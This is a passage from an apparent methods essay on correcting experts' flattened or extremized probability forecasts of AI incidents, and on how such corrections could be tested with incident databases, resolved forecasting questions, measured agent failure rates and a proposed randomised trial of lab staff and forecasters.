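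This evidence doesn't show that extremizing works for rare events. A factor of 2.43 turns a panel's 5% into 0.08%, and a factor of √3 turns 1% into 0.035%. If 1% was right, 0.035% is nearly 30 times too low, yet the error would worsen the expected Brier score by only about 0.0001. Alur and colleagues measured an improvement more than 60 times as large, which came mostly from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. A factor can therefore improve the average score on an ordinary set of questions while making forecasts of the rare events among them much less accurate.

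### When extremizing makes a forecast worse

Extremizing assumes that the forecast is already on the right side of 50%, and makes it worse if it isn't. It also backfires when judges are overconfident. Baron and colleagues found some cases in which the best *a* was below 1, presumably because the original answers were much too extreme. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the more general worry that analysts, who are free to choose the factor, may choose one that happens to suit their data.

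Shared information weakens the case for extremizing. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, point out that every expert's forecast includes some weight on the prior, so averaging the forecasts counts the prior several times. One of their rules removes the excess. In the earlier example, three judges each sampled 18 different cases, started from a prior worth two imaginary cases, and answered 5.9% on average. The rule gives each answer a weight of (2 + 18) ÷ (2 + 54), or 0.357. These weights add up to 1.07, so the prior of 50% gets a weight of −0.07. The result is 2.8%, the same answer that someone who had seen all 54 cases would give.

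This is the same arithmetic as inverting the linear form with α at about 0.07 and the prior in place of the equal share. Satopää and Ungar (2015) propose a similar linear correction for forecasts of quantities. But if all three judges had seen the same 18 cases, any extremizing would make the answer less accurate. Experts on AI risk read many of the same papers and incident reports, so they may be closer to this case than to the one where judges have separate evidence.

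Analysts can't usually tell from the forecasts alone how much to extremize. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) describes two calibrated experts who forecast an event every day. For the first third of the days, the first expert says 1/3 and the second says 2/3. For the middle third they both say 1/3, and for the last third the first says 2/3 and the second says 1/3. For both to be calibrated, the event must never happen in the middle third and must happen on two thirds of the days in each of the others. When the experts agree on 1/3, the true probability is 0, and even strong extremizing doesn't move the forecast that far. When they disagree, their average is 1/2, which extremizing leaves unchanged, although the true probability is 2/3. Here the pattern of forecasts is enough to work out the true probabilities, but often the same pattern fits many different sets of them.

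### Away from 50% or away from the equal share

For a yes/no question, extremizing with a factor *a* is the same as inverting the odds form with α = 1 − 1/*a*. The factor of 1.78 for the median of the more expert forecasters corresponds to an α of 0.44. Much of that factor compensates for information that each forecaster lacked, so it doesn't show that they flattened their answers that heavily.

For a longer list, the two corrections can move an answer in opposite directions. The table shows the effect of corrections of equal strength (*a* = √3 and α = 0.42) on one outcome in a list of five.

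| Stated probability | Extremized away from 50% | Unflattened away from 20%, odds form |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 8.3% | 20% |
| 30% | 18.7% | 38.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 73.4% |
| 60% | 66.9% | 84.8% |

Extremizing lowers a stated 30% because it is below 50%, while unflattening raises it because it is above the equal share. Even a mild correction, with α at 0.1, raises 30% to about 31% in both the linear and the odds form. Lichtendahl and colleagues make a similar point about Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%.

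Extremizing each outcome in a list separately also produces impossible totals. If a panel gave all five outcomes 20%, each would fall to 8.3%, for a total of about 42%. An analyst can instead raise all five probabilities to the power *a* and rescale them to total 100%. This method leaves equal shares unchanged and is the reverse of Suleymanov's rule.

Correcting the same error by both unflattening and extremizing is a serious mistake. An extremizing factor estimated from raw answers to seed questions already compensates for any flattening in them. If that factor is √3, extremizing a panel's answer of 5% to a yes/no question gives 0.6%. Unflattening the answer first lowers the result to 0.3% if α is 0.1, and to 0.02% if α is 0.4. An analyst who has good reason to use both corrections should unflatten the seed answers before estimating the factor from them, so that the factor covers only the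 remaining error.

### Combining experts who divide the future differently

Experts don't always think in the same categories. A security engineer may divide data losses by how the attacker got in, and a lawyer by which law applies. Bordley's *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* warns that forcing experts to use one list can make their answers less informative. It offers a rule for updating a decision-maker's belief from the probabilities experts give for their different categories.

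If experts flatten their answers, the analyst also has to record which list of options each expert used. In the earlier example, one expert answered 5.9% to a yes/no question and another answered 2.9% to a five-way question. The linear form corrects both to 1% if the analyst removes the equal share that matches each expert's list. If the analyst averages the two answers first and then corrects the 4.4% average, the result is −0.7% using the yes/no share and 2.7% using the five-way share.

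*Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* develops a method that lets experts assess only the events they feel able to judge and handles contradictory answers. But removing contradictions doesn't necessarily remove flattening. Suppose one expert puts the chance of any data loss at 14%, while others put the chance of a reportable loss at 5.9% and the chance of only smaller losses at 13.1%. The last two should add up to the first, but they total 19%. The closest consistent figures, measured by squared distance, are 15.7%, 4.2% and 11.4%. If the evidence supports 1% for a reportable loss, moving from 5.9% to 4.2% is an improvement, but the estimate is still about four times what it should be.

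### What to publish

An analyst who corrects a panel's answers should publish the raw answers, the exact wording and list of possibilities, the adjustment, and the results for a range of plausible weights in both forms. For the made-up panel of 400 experts, the summary could look like this:

| Estimate of a reportable loss | Probability | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, yes/no | 8.0% | 6.6% to 9.4% |
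| Raw, five possibilities | 5.0% | 3.6% to 6.4% |
| Corrected, linear form, α = 0.10 | 3.3% | 0.8% to 5.9% |
| Corrected, odds form, α = 0.36 | 2.1% | 0.6% to 7.9% |

If the company must add safeguards when the probability of an incident is above 1%, all four estimates lead to the same decision, although the corrected intervals extend below that limit. If the limit is 3%, the decision depends on the choice of formula, and the analyst should say so.

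Most panels will have no measured weight, but the analyst can show what several weights would imply, starting from zero. For a raw answer of 5% among five possibilities, a weight of 0 leaves the answer unchanged, while a weight of 0.2 lowers it to 1.3% in the linear form and 3.4% in the odds form. The raw figure should remain the main estimate, because nothing about this panel supports a different one. Publishing the individual answers also lets others redo the correction once a better weight is available. They can't do this if the analyst has released only corrected figures and changed the negative ones to zero.

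## How can a correction be tested when serious incidents are rare?

If a correction lowers an estimate of annual risk from 5% to 1%, a year without an incident is little evidence of whether the correction was right, because the chance of such a year is 95% under the first estimate and 99% under the second. Telling the two estimates apart takes many outcomes, and serious AI incidents provide few. For now, most testing has to use other events, or checks that don't need outcomes.

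### How many questions it takes

Suppose a panel answers 5% to each of a series of yes/no questions, the correction changes every answer to 1%, and the true probability is 1%. Each question that passes without an incident favours the correction by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042. Each incident favours the raw answer by a factor of five. These factors multiply, so it takes 73 questions without an incident for the evidence to favour the correction by 20 to 1, and about 40 more questions for each incident that happens.

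Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition and give the average:

average gain per question = 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.95) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.05) = 0.0247

Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires a total gain of ln 20, or about 3.0. At an average gain of 0.0247 per question, the first comparison takes about 120 questions. Comparing 0.1% with 0.5% takes about 1,250, because the average gain is only 0.0024. A company that asked 12 independent questions a year would need ten years for the first comparison and more than a century for the second. In the first comparison, the chance of having reached 20 to 1 after 120 questions is about two in three, and raising it to 90% takes about 230 questions.

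The number of yes/no questions needed also depends on how far flattening moves the answer. The table shows the average number needed to favour the underlying probability over the stated one by 20 to 1 when α is 0.1.

| Underlying probability | Stated, linear | Questions needed | Stated, odds | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 63 | 0.2% | 9,700 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 92 | 1.6% | 2,300 |
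| 10% | 14% | 410 | 12.2% | 1,250 |
| 20% | 23% | 1,140 | 22.3% | 1,900 |

Linear flattening distorts estimates most for rare events, and it is also easiest to detect there, but flattening in the odds form is hard to detect whether events are rare or common.

All these figures assume independent questions, but AI incidents are often linked because many companies use the same few models. Suppose 120 questions fall into 12 groups of ten, one group for each underlying model, with a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes in the same group. The usual adjustment multiplies the number of questions needed by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8, which raises it from 120 to about 340. If companies that share a model always fail together, ten questions provide only as much information as one, and the number needed rises to 1,200.

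### Minor incidents and the databases that list them

A correction can be tested on minor incidents, which happen often enough for forecasts to be compared with outcomes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that other safety-critical fields already forecast incident frequency, while the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage. Public databases are the obvious source of outcomes, but they record what journalists noticed, which can be very different from what happened.

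*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares media-based and mandatory reporting of self-driving car incidents. The AI Incident Database relies on media reports, while California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database never listed more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12. Allowing for late reports raised it to 0.20 at most, which was still not statistically significant. A forecaster who predicted the collisions perfectly would therefore have appeared to have almost no skill if scored against the database.

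Even what counts as one incident is uncertain. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the same database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Some entries covered many cases, so the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. A question about "the number of incidents" could therefore resolve at 12 if it counts entries or at 100,000 if it counts conversations.

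Missing reports are the most dangerous problem for testing a correction, because their effect looks just like flattening. Suppose a panel estimates a 5% chance for each event, 5% of the events happen, and the database records one in five of those. The observed rate is then 1%. After about 120 questions, the analyst would have what looks like strong evidence for correcting estimates that were already accurate.

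The gaps in incident databases are also systematic. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies, and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) adds that they miss harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot. The size of the gaps can also change during a test. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public attention to AI brings in more reports, while incidents that have become routine get less coverage.

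Mengesha and colleagues recommend comparing trends, which are less sensitive to reporting bias as long as the bias stays the same. Trends don't help much in testing a correction, because the chance that a database will list more incidents next quarter than this one is often close to 50%, where flattening has almost no effect on estimates for a yes/no question.

Mandatory reports are better for testing a correction, especially when they come with a measure of use, such as miles driven. Few such reports are public. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's SB 53 covers only a handful of developers and requires no public disclosure, and the European Union's rules don't require authorities to share the reports they receive.

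A correction that works on minor incidents may still fail on rare ones, because the linear and odds forms can fit mid-range answers equally well.

### AI questions that have already resolved

Forecasters have also answered many near-term questions about AI whose outcomes are now known. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers. Some questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from its models. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three ratings.

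Applying the linear correction with α = 0.1 to those answers would have made them slightly less accurate, raising the Brier score from 0.258 to 0.261. This is very weak evidence against the correction, because if the forecasts were right and the events independent, all three would happen about one time in nine. The events were also not independent, since they were decisions by one company about its own models.

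The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers more outcomes, with 38 of its 172 questions resolved by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Correcting the 2.3% as a flattened yes/no answer, using the odds form with α at 0.1, would have lowered it to 1.5%, further from the actual outcome.

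The same tournament shows how a correction can pass a test too easily. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. On such questions, pushing low answers toward zero improves the score even if flattening hadn't raised them. Accuracy on the resolved questions also had no significant correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so it is little help in deciding whose catastrophe estimates need correcting.

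Larger question sets exist, but few of their questions concern rare events. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a 2026 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus with 297 questions on many subjects. Ten professional forecasters also answered 99 of them. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that recalibrating forecasting bots' answers with a log-odds curve improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. Like the gains from extremizing, these improvements come mostly from probabilities in the middle of the scale.

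Mistakes in recording outcomes matter far more for rare events. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) used AI models to resolve 1,499 questions, 29% of them as "yes". An expert check of 100 of the results found four errors, including one "yes" that should have been "no". That is a good record for ordinary questions, but if 1% of non-incidents are recorded as incidents, an event with a probability of 1% will seem to happen about 2% of the time.

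### Questions whose answer is a rate

The tests above need many yes/no outcomes because each one carries little information. A question about a measured rate carries much more. Lorenz and Fritz used such rates to test their simulated panels. They would reject a method that was inaccurate on these stand-ins, but would not treat accuracy on them as proof that the method works.

A company could create similar questions for low probabilities. It could run an AI agent 10,000 times in a test environment and count how often the agent deletes a record it was told to keep. If this happens in 1% of runs, the company knows the rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. Staff who haven't seen the result then estimate the chance of the failure in a single run. If they answer 5.9%, their estimate is much too high, but one question can't show whether the cause is general flattening or a mistaken belief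 about this agent. Asking about twenty different failures would help to separate the two.

The result still may not apply to serious incidents. People may find it easier to imagine 10,000 test runs than one year of use. A test environment also leaves out attackers who adapt and employees who approve the wrong request.

### Checks that need no outcome

A correction that works should bring estimates of the same risk closer together when the questions divide the possible outcomes differently. An analyst can check this without waiting for an incident, even when the risk is a catastrophe. But the check is uninformative if it uses the same answers from which the weight was estimated. In the earlier example of 400 experts, both groups' averages corrected to 3.3% only because the formula forced them to agree.

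The analyst should take the weight α from one set of questions and apply it to another. Suppose two new groups are asked about a different incident, and one averages 6.8% on a yes/no question while the other averages 3.8% on a five-way question. With α still at 0.1, both averages correct to 2%, so the correction succeeds. If the averages were 6.8% and 6%, they would correct to 2% and 4.4%, widening the disagreement.

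Agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, however, since a rule that replaced every answer with 1% would pass this check perfectly. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about internal checks on risk models, such as whether the most important inputs stay the same when different experts supply the numbers. These checks make a model less vulnerable to bad inputs but can't guarantee that it describes the real world.

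### A trial with lab staff and forecasters

A randomised trial could combine these tests. In the design below, 100 staff from several AI companies and 100 forecasters with good track records answer the same questions from the same briefing. A computer randomly selects which questions each person sees as yes/no questions and which as a choice among five outcomes. Everyone reads all five outcomes first, and the order of the questions varies.

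| Stage | Questions | Answers per person | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 200 minor incidents in the next month | 20 | Choose the formula and estimate each group's α |
| Second wave | 400 new minor incidents | 40 | Compare raw and corrected answers with outcomes |
| Second wave | 20 failure rates, each measured in 10,000 test runs | 20 | Test the correction between about 0.1% and 2% |
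| Second wave | 5 serious incidents in the next year | 5 | Check whether corrected answers agree across formats |

If individual answers have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the first wave would measure each group's α in the linear form to within about 0.03. The 400 outcomes in the second wave would be roughly enough to test a linear correction with α = 0.1 if the incidents are independent and have a probability of about 10%. They would probably be too few to test the odds form, and that test would have to rely mostly on the measured failure rates.

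The main outcome should be the logarithmic score, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a set of forecasts gave to what happened. Unlike the Brier score, it heavily penalises a forecast of 0.01% for something that occurs. With natural logarithms, a difference of 3.0 between two totals means that one set of forecasts gave the outcomes, taken together, about 20 times the probability that the other did.

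The researchers should publish the rule for adopting the correction before the second wave. It could require all of the following:

- The 400 outcomes favour the corrected panel averages over the raw ones by at least 20 to 1.
- The corrected average is closer to the measured rate, in log odds, for at least 15 of the 20 failures. Luck alone would produce this about one time in fifty.
- The correction at least halves the average gap between formats on the serious incidents.
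- No corrected average is zero or negative.

If only the last two conditions hold, the companies would publish corrected figures beside the raw ones but keep using the raw ones. If the outcomes favour the raw answers by 20 to 1, they would drop the correction. The plan also has to name one main comparison. When the raw answers are right, a single comparison has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 to 1 against them, but trying two formulas on two groups makes four comparisons, which could raise the chance of at least one false success to 20%.

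Passing this test would justify using the correction for this kind of question and these kinds of people. If the companies also used it for a catastrophe that has never happened, they would be assuming that people judge the probability of that catastrophe in much the same way as they judge the probability of a deleted record.

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a good example of how to publish the results. It shows experts' median forecasts for six events next to versions adjusted for the experts' pessimism, and it still lists questions that have been resolved or cancelled.

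### When staff have a stake in the answer

Lab staff may give low estimates to avoid delaying their product, or high ones to win more money for safety work. Random assignment spreads these motives evenly between the two formats, but it doesn't remove their effect. Suppose staff whose honest answers would be 5.9% in one format and 2.9% in the other halve every figure. The gap between the formats falls from 3 percentage points to 1.5, and the estimated α falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The staff would then seem to flatten less than the forecasters, but only because they halved their answers.

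Some indirect evidence suggests that working in the industry doesn't distort forecasts much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the beliefs of industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy professionals on its expert panel. But those were general questions about AI, and forecasts about one's own product are more open to bias. The trial should therefore pay everyone a fixed fee and hide individual answers from managers.

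Staff can also influence the outcomes, since they may decide whether a failure goes into the incident register. Outsiders can't easily check, because developers' internal reports are generally closed to them, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Jackson and colleagues report that the same organisation shouldn't both help to build a risk model and audit it. They cite NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, which was created because airlines hesitated to share data directly with regulators. They also suggest legal protection for companies that disclose risks in good faith. In the trial, an outside body with access to the agents' logs could resolve the questions without seeing the forecasts.

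The test also needs a rule for cancelled questions. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, and the median answer was 40%. OpenAI then removed the category from its framework, so the question could not be resolved. If companies tend to drop a category when its risk is rising, leaving out cancelled questions will make incidents look rarer than they are and a downward correction look better than it is. The researchers should score these questions once as incidents and once as non-incidents, and adopt the correction only if it passes both times.
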